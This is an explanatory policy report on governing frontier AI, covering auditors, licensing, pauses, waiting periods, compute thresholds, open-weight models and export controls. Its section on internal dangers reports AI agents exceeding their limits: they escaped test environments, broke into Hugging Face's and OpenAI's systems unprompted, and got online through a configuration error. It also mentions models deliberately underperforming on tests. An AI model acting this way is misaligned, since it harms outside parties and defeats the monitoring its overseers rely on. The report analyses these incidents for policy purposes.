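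Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used to rely on philanthropy, including a grant of about $2.2 million (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research General Support*). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised money from investors and planned to keep evaluating frontier models while building tools to monitor AI agents. It wanted to offer the tools first to leading developers and users of agents.

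If Apollo sold a monitoring tool to a developer and then evaluated that developer's monitoring, it would be judging its own product, much as Andersen did at Enron. There is no public evidence that Apollo has done this. It has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. A rule against selling products to a developer it evaluates would be stronger protection, but would also prevent Apollo from selling to some of its most likely customers.

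### What evaluators may publish

Each project usually has its own confidential contract, so the public rarely learns what an evaluator was allowed to examine or publish. OpenAI has released excerpts from its testing agreements, but Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. Companies also often refuse to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, and such training could make the questions useless for the next test.

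Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that let a developer correct factual errors and add its response to the report, but not change the conclusions. The contracts could also guarantee the evaluator future access, whatever it finds.

Some secrecy is reasonable. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but the attacks show why developers worry about sharing more.

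### How government testers compare with the laboratories

Brundage and colleagues estimate that in January 2026 UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. CAISI had substantially fewer resources. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20.

A developer that only just counts as "very large" under H.R. 9925 spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, nearly 40 times UK AISI's budget. Few US civil servants can earn a salary above about $200,000, and AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times that. Even METR, which sets its own salaries, has found it harder to recruit because of what Barnes called "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

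No public figures allow a fair comparison of computing power. But OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which shows how much outsiders can need. Congress could require developers to provide the computing power for official tests, so that an agency wouldn't have to buy it or ask for it as a favor.

A government tester doesn't need to match a developer's whole staff, because finding one serious flaw in a safety claim takes much less work than building the model, as METR's three-week tests show. But an agency that had to approve every frontier model would have to assess the difficult ones too.

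### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape regulation to suit themselves. A rule may be worth billions to a few companies but cost each member of the public very little, so the companies lobby much harder. This influence, known as regulatory capture, can also arise without lobbying. An agency may come to rely on a company's account of its own technology, as the FAA did with Boeing's 737 MAX, or its staff may hope to work for the company later.

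Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that its regulator, the PCAOB, planned to inspect. The lists came through former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and one current PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. An AI developer that obtained a regulator's secret test questions could similarly train its model to pass the test.

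A waiting period before staff can join a company they have inspected would reduce this temptation. It might also put off AI experts who plan to spend only a few years in government. Paying them more during the waiting period would help, but a small agency may not be able to afford it.

Regulators can also face political pressure from the officials who oversee them. The PCAOB has a guaranteed source of money, but the SEC can replace its board and cut its budget. CAISI has less protection, since it is part of the Commerce Department, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Private auditors are less exposed to political pressure, but they are paid by clients and so have a financial reason to please them.

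### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Evidence | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fees and rechecks together | Large drop in false reports in Gujarat | Few qualified auditors |
| Pooled fees alone | No separate test in Gujarat | Developers could still shop for a lenient auditor |
| Mandatory rotation | Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports | Each new auditor has to learn how the company works |
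| Public inspectors | Long use in nuclear power and auditing, but no clean measure of their effect | Low pay and political pressure |
| Whistleblower protection | Long use in finance, little experience in frontier AI | Fear of losing a job or valuable shares |
| Legal protection for researchers | Established idea in computer security, largely untried for AI | Telling researchers from attackers |

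The Gujarat package is the only one of these tested in a randomized experiment. If it were applied to AI, a public body would approve a list of auditors, assign one to each developer and pay the auditors from a fund. CAISI could repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests, and the most accurate auditors would earn more. A levy of 0.1% of annual revenue would raise $5 million from a developer with $5 billion in revenue, enough for several audits at AAL-2, the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

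Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex businesses, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, choosing among them at random would add little. But the developer still couldn't fire its auditor over a bad report, and that protection matters more than random selection.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is so little evidence. They mention that insurers could also pay the fees, since an insurer loses money if an auditor underestimates a risk. This would work less well for a catastrophe so large that the insurer couldn't pay the claims.

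Whistleblowers can reveal what an auditor never thought to ask about, such as a test that the developer left out of its records. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but the law is too new to tell whether they will speak up.

Legal protection would make researchers less dependent on a developer's permission. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a developer notices when someone spreads a harmful task across several accounts. The test works only if the developer doesn't know about it, so the researcher has to break the terms of service and risk a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. But this wouldn't help them examine models that a developer keeps to itself.

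## Whether a check at release comes too late

A developer's strongest models are often ones it hasn't released. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the public couldn't yet use the model behind them, so a check at release would have come too late. Some people therefore want checks to begin before staff use a model, or even before the developer trains it.

### Dangers inside the laboratory

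A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, and no licensing office can recall the copy.

A model can also exceed its limits while the developer is still testing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability. They escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A law requiring thorough hacking tests before release would have required a test much like this one. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

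The developer may also use a model to build a stronger one before any outsider has reviewed the first. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, research that used to take a year takes about seven months. By the time a licensing office had spent six months reviewing one model, the developer might have nearly finished the next with that model's help.

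Refusing a release license could make this problem worse, because the developer could keep the model and use it for research. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that staff are already debating whether to keep models internal. More than two dozen sources described the debates to her, and many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. Her sources are anonymous and make up a small part of the industry, but the difficulty they describe in containing models fits the incidents OpenAI has disclosed. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

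A check at release is still useful against misuse. Most criminals can't use a model until the developer releases it, and a few thousand monitored employees pose less risk than 100 million strangers. The case for earlier checks is mainly about theft, loss of control and faster research.

### OpenAI's pauses

| Date in 2026 | What the developer did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face |
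| By August 18 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold | The attack, and signs that Astra had Critical hacking abilities |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access |
| November | Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January | To improve security and alignment |
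| November 30 | Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models for capabilities research | An experiment with a speed limit |

The August pause was only partial, since OpenAI kept doing smaller training runs to study how its models behaved. The new safeguards included monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

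The new monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour is a long time for a skilled hacking model. Claude Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known Windows flaw. By November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI's system paused the work automatically if a research model reached the internet.

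The September pause is mixed evidence about these safeguards. The monitors detected a model exploiting a configuration error to get online, and OpenAI stopped its most important work for 11 days. But the incident came only a month after OpenAI had announced stronger barriers between its research models and the internet.

Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI now tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. This is an important time to check because the model then gets access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI decides for itself whether the model passes.

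### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei explains that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

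The 14-day wait applies to each new model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but can use it for other work. annawang's proposed fixed wait was stricter, since staff could have used a new checkpoint only for safety testing.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He hopes this would keep developers from reaching "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without people taking part in the process or understanding it.

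### How much time these steps gain

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the group's model of AI development, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, to compare when AI reaches certain milestones with and without the delay. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and improve existing models in the meantime, so the postponed run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than the model's estimate.

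Waiting periods have a larger effect, at least if developers keep to them as AI takes over more of the research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
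|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months* | 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

*Lifland's estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

These figures are medians from a very wide range. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much work as they would in 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. If superintelligence is six models away and there is a 60-day wait before each model, they lose 120 days in total. With 14-day waits, they lose about 28 days in total.

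If AI speeds up research less than this, the waits would gain even less time. For example, a 60-day wait would delay research by about five days if each model made research only 1.1 times as fast. But there would also be less need to slow down.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these steps provides nearly that much time. But the training delay was also meant to allow Anthropic to secure the weights before there was a more valuable model to steal. If Anthropic's security is much better in January, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days.

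### Turning a speed limit into law

The SAFE AI Act, a planned bill to put government evaluators inside AI companies, would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. This limit would restrain automated research, because a developer whose models were improving too quickly would have to slow whatever was causing it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released only an outline in November, and the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

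To enforce a limit on growth, the government would need a measure of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes one candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to set thresholds where developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going further, but it has not proposed exact thresholds.

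Perplexity can be measured precisely, but a developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Tests of hacking or research ability would catch more of these gains, but a model might deliberately do badly on them.

It may be easier to measure what the developer does. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would regulate developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe its two main limits, which would begin in April 2027. One caps the share of a developer's computing power that can go to frontier research, including research done by AI agents. The other is a waiting period before the developer can use a new model to automate frontier research.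 During that period, the developer could still train and test the model, sell it to customers or use it for safety and security. The group supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors.

| Limit on | What an inspector would measure | How a developer might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capabilities | Scores on agreed tests | Improve abilities that the tests miss |
| Computing power for research | Share of chip time spent on research | Label research as product work |
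| Research use of new models | Records of which model did which work | Label research as safety work |

A percentage cap also lets research grow with the company. Under a 50% cap, a developer with one million chips could use 500,000 for research. If it bought another million, it could use one million for research but would have to use the rest for something else.

SB 27's waiting period starts from the last change to the model's weights, so a developer can't train a model further after the wait and use the improved version immediately. But a company that updates its models every week would have to keep an older version for research.

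Lifland prefers limits on research computing power to rules that block a model until its safeguards catch up with its capabilities. A regulator can count chip-hours without deciding whether a safety case is convincing. But a cap applies equally to careful and reckless developers, so it is a poor substitute for checking how they use the computing power it still allows them.

### People who want to stop

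In December, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) responded to the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in fog too thick to see through. Amodei wanted to slow the car down, but Häggström answered, "You need to stop the car!"

People who hold this view don't think a better licensing office would help, because an applicant would have to show that its model was safe enough, and they believe nobody can currently do this for superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want an immediate worldwide halt. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes their demands, which include a treaty to monitor computing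 power, a ban on research that enables more capable AI and, as a last resort, the destruction of rogue data centers.

Others want a pause that could end. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

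The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would turn much of this into US law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. This is a serious problem for any ban meant to stop superintelligence early, because useful products may already show the warning signs. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

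Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than the US lead over China, so he doesn't think a slowdown in one country would be enough.

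### Harder to observe

Anyone can see when a developer starts selling a model, but internal use is harder to verify. To learn whether staff used a new model for capabilities research soon after training ended, an inspector would need the model's logs and enough expertise to understand the work. Even then, some work would be hard to classify. For example, if the model writes a faster data-processing program, both the safety team and the team building the next model may use it.

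Inspectors who work inside the company would help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. They get a secure place to work on site and procedures for talking to employees and resolving disputes. Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. These arrangements make upstream rules more practical than they were a year ago, but the companies agreed to them voluntarily. A speed limit would give a developer a strong reason to restrict what the evaluators see, so the law would have to guarantee their access.

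### Slower work on defenses

A pause can also delay safety researchers, who need to study the strongest models. When OpenAI halted work on Astra in August, it moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first, but some of that research presumably had to wait too. Cyber defenders also have what OpenAI thinks is a brief advantage now, before attackers get equally capable models.

This objection is stronger against a general pause than against a waiting period. SB 27 would let a developer use a new model for safety and security from the first day and offer it to defenders outside the company. But the exemption would have to be narrow, because research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

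### The cost of slowing down alone

Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Lifland's estimate of two to three days suggests that Anthropic gave up much less. Both could be right, since Anthropic may launch one model six weeks late while its research barely slows. But a delay that barely sets a company back probably doesn't gain the world much time either.

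In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. A shared limit would remove much of the pressure within the United States, but foreign developers might ignore it.

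### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to arrange a shared limit among themselves may break the law. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

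A company can normally slow down on its own, even after a rival does, so the subscribers will need to show more than similar statements. A week before the suit, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Talking to employees about a possible agreement does not amount to making one. But the suit could discourage companies from discussing a pause, because defending themselves would be expensive even if they won.

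Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Companies could also ask the president to approve an agreement under the Defense Production Act. A legal speed limit would be simpler, because companies wouldn't need to agree with each other to follow the same law.

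## Whether national rules can hold against foreign rivals and open-weight models

A US law that limited the speed of AI development, or required licenses or audits, would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. A developer might also train a model without permission and escape detection. Controlled abilities might reach others through theft, copying or independent work (diffusion). Developers might also move their work to a country with looser rules (displacement).

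Foreign rivals weaken a national rule mainly when the danger is misuse, because a criminal who can't use one model can download another. They matter much less for accidents inside an American laboratory. A rule that kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's systems would have been just as useful whatever China's Moonshot was building.

### Finding an unlicensed training run

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take about 32,000 chips 90 days. Including cooling, the chips would use roughly 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 35,000 American homes.

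A training run of that size leaves records. Chip sellers know who bought large numbers of chips, power companies know which buildings use that much electricity, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. But a data center looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Cloud companies can help because they know who rented the chips, how many worked together and for how long. The US government already relies on such checks for some chip sales to China, which a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows only if the recipient screens its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

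A determined developer could rent chips from several cloud companies under different names, or use newer methods that split training between distant sites. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a stronger check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep records of how it trained each model. Inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. This would require new software on the chips and the cooperation of whoever controls them. Without that cooperation, the US government might detect a large training run in China but couldn't stop it.

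### How efficiency wears down a compute threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

Eight months works out to a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The example below rounds this to three and assumes a dangerous ability takes exactly 10²⁶ operations to train today.

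| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for 90 days | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | $46 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | $15 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | $5 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 | $0.6 million |

A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would stop covering new models with this ability almost immediately. After five years, a developer could train such a model on 130 chips, far too few to stand out in electricity records. If the ability took *k* times the threshold today and efficiency improved by a factor of *g* each year, the compute required would fall below the threshold after ln *k* / ln *g* years. For *k* = 5, that is about 18 months.

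Actual models have fallen below the legal thresholds even faster. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) lists estimates of training computation next to scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, having used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train it. Less than seven months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. This is 86 times less computation, and below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Better training methods probably explain only part of the difference, because the Grok figure is speculative and Moonshot may have trained its model on answers from stronger ones.

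Legislators could lower the computation threshold every year, but it would soon cover many harmless models. A fixed threshold still helps catch the first developer to build a model with a new ability, since that developer usually needs the most computation. The time this gains depends on how quickly other developers follow.

### How far open models trail

Edwards and Emberson measured the average gap since January 2026 between the best closed models and the best open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different general index and counted the days since a closed model first reached the best open model's score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only hacking. CAISI has tested individual Chinese models, including DeepSeek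 V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
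| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | General | 93 days |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, even by accident, so the private results are probably the better guide.

How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends on the test. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it did much worse at hacking in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws,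 it never wrote an attack that took full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open models sometimes generalize less well than their scores suggest, though he co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Stronger safeguards would not have helped much, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can remove them.

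### How long a domestic rule can protect

If American developers keep strong safeguards on a new hacking ability, a criminal may have to wait about four to seven months for an open model with the same ability. For general abilities, the wait is about three to eight months. These estimates count from a closed model's public release. If the developer first spends two months testing the model or sharing it with defenders, the defenders get two more months to prepare.

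Whether a licensing office can extend this time depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose an open equivalent normally appears 180 days after a closed model's release, and the office delays that release by 60 days. A rival that works independently will still finish 180 days after the original release date, but one that learns from the closed model's answers can't start until the public gets access, so it might not finish until day 240.

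Fable 5 came out on June 9. Less than five months later, on November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher overall score. Amazon published Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on December 1, and Raschka puts its score about level with Fable 5's. A US law could have kept Ergo's weights private, but people could already get that level of general ability from Kimi. Neither score shows that these models can match Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, at hacking.

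Defenders may need more time than the lag allows. At the pace open-source maintainers kept in the first 45 days of Project Glasswing, they would need more than ten months to patch all the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by then. Defenders could save time by starting with software that hospitals and power companies use, and by getting updates to users as soon as a fix becomes public. The delay between a public fix and the update is already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

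A few months would help less against biological weapons. In that time, a government might get companies that make DNA to screen their orders, but it couldn't put better air filters in most public buildings.

Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Suppressing open weights would take such tools away from defenders, and from people who might not otherwise be able to afford them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with little commercial market.

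### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports the allegation that the companies had taken billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024. The agencies listed which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

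China rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. It also reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one of several factors in the developers' progress. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. US officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

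There is some evidence that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. An anonymous source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. This single account doesn't show that Z.ai needed American models' answers to build GLM-5.5. The company is also making progress of its own. It released GLM-5.4 that month and says a new design lets the model match others about three to four times its size.

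A license could require developers to verify their heaviest users and look for coordinated accounts. Such checks would slow copying but couldn't end it, because someone distilling a model can spread requests over thousands of accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's.

### The November rule on remote use of chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips elsewhere. The Business Times cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need a license to buy such chips, according to Quartz (2026). They could still rent the chips from other companies.

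A rule that took effect on November 19 covers rented computing power. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert the chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around existing limits.

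People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but might need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. A longer gap would matter because an open model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If each new model starts two months behind and is replaced after six months, the lag averages five months. If it is replaced after a year, the lag averages eight.

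The rule could therefore give defenders about three more months, provided no other open developer filled the gap. Amazon could fill it, because the rule doesn't limit American companies' use of chips. The rule also doesn't make Chinese models safer, since Moonshot can still publish whatever it manages to train without passing any US test.

### Applying rules beyond the border

A government can make foreign developers meet its requirements before they sell to its citizens. The EU's AI Act already covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. An American licensing law could do the same and forbid American cloud companies to host unapproved models. This would affect developers that want American customers, but wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading an open model's weights. The regulator could, however, test open models without the developer's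 help. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review doesn't cover open models.

Domestic rules can require developers to protect their models from theft. Theft is the fastest way for capabilities to spread, because it gives a rival the model itself with no lag. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments. A license could require a higher level for more dangerous models, and auditors could check compliance. Foreign competition makes these security requirements more valuable, which is one of the best arguments for domestic rules.

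Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests or licenses, as they often do for aircraft. Developers would then face fewer repeated reviews and gain less by moving between member countries. Governments can already test models together, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. But developers might seek approval from the most lenient member, so each country would need the right to block a model that another had approved, much as China, the EU and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did.

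The most ambitious option is an international agreement with inspections. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version of this in which an international body would certify countries whose AI rules met shared standards. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips. For inspections, governments could declare their large data centers and chip stocks, and inspectors could use checks like Shavit's to find out how the chips had been used.

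An international AI agreement would need inspections of undeclared sites as well as declared ones. Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons program while international inspectors visited the sites it had declared. But the right to inspect undeclared sites may not be enough. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has let members demand an inspection of any site in another member country, and no member did so in the first 25 years. AI inspectors might also learn trade secrets, so both the United States and China would have reason to limit their access. A bargain could offer China a legal supply of chips in return for accepting inspections. The current US policy of denying China chips gives the United States something to trade, but it also gives China a reason to build its own.

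### Falling behind

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. If a licensing office had held Fable 5.1 back for 90 days, Kimi, an unlicensed Chinese model, might have reached the public almost four weeks before it. Anthropic would have had less money for research if customers had switched to Kimi, and users would have had a model with removable safeguards. Axios reported that as recently as July, American policymakers were taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

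Competition from foreign rivals is a strong argument against long reviews of every release, but a weaker one against short reviews of a few dangerous models. A review delays sales more than research. The American lead also appears to be longer in hacking, where the case for a review is strongest. Chinese developers also have to pass a check before public launch, though it mostly covers what chatbots say.

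Moving abroad would be difficult for an American developer. US law could cover the company wherever it trained its models, so it would have to move its headquarters too. It would then lose the November rule's exemption, which lets companies with US headquarters receive chips in countries such as Malaysia without a license. An earlier rule would have gone further by requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.

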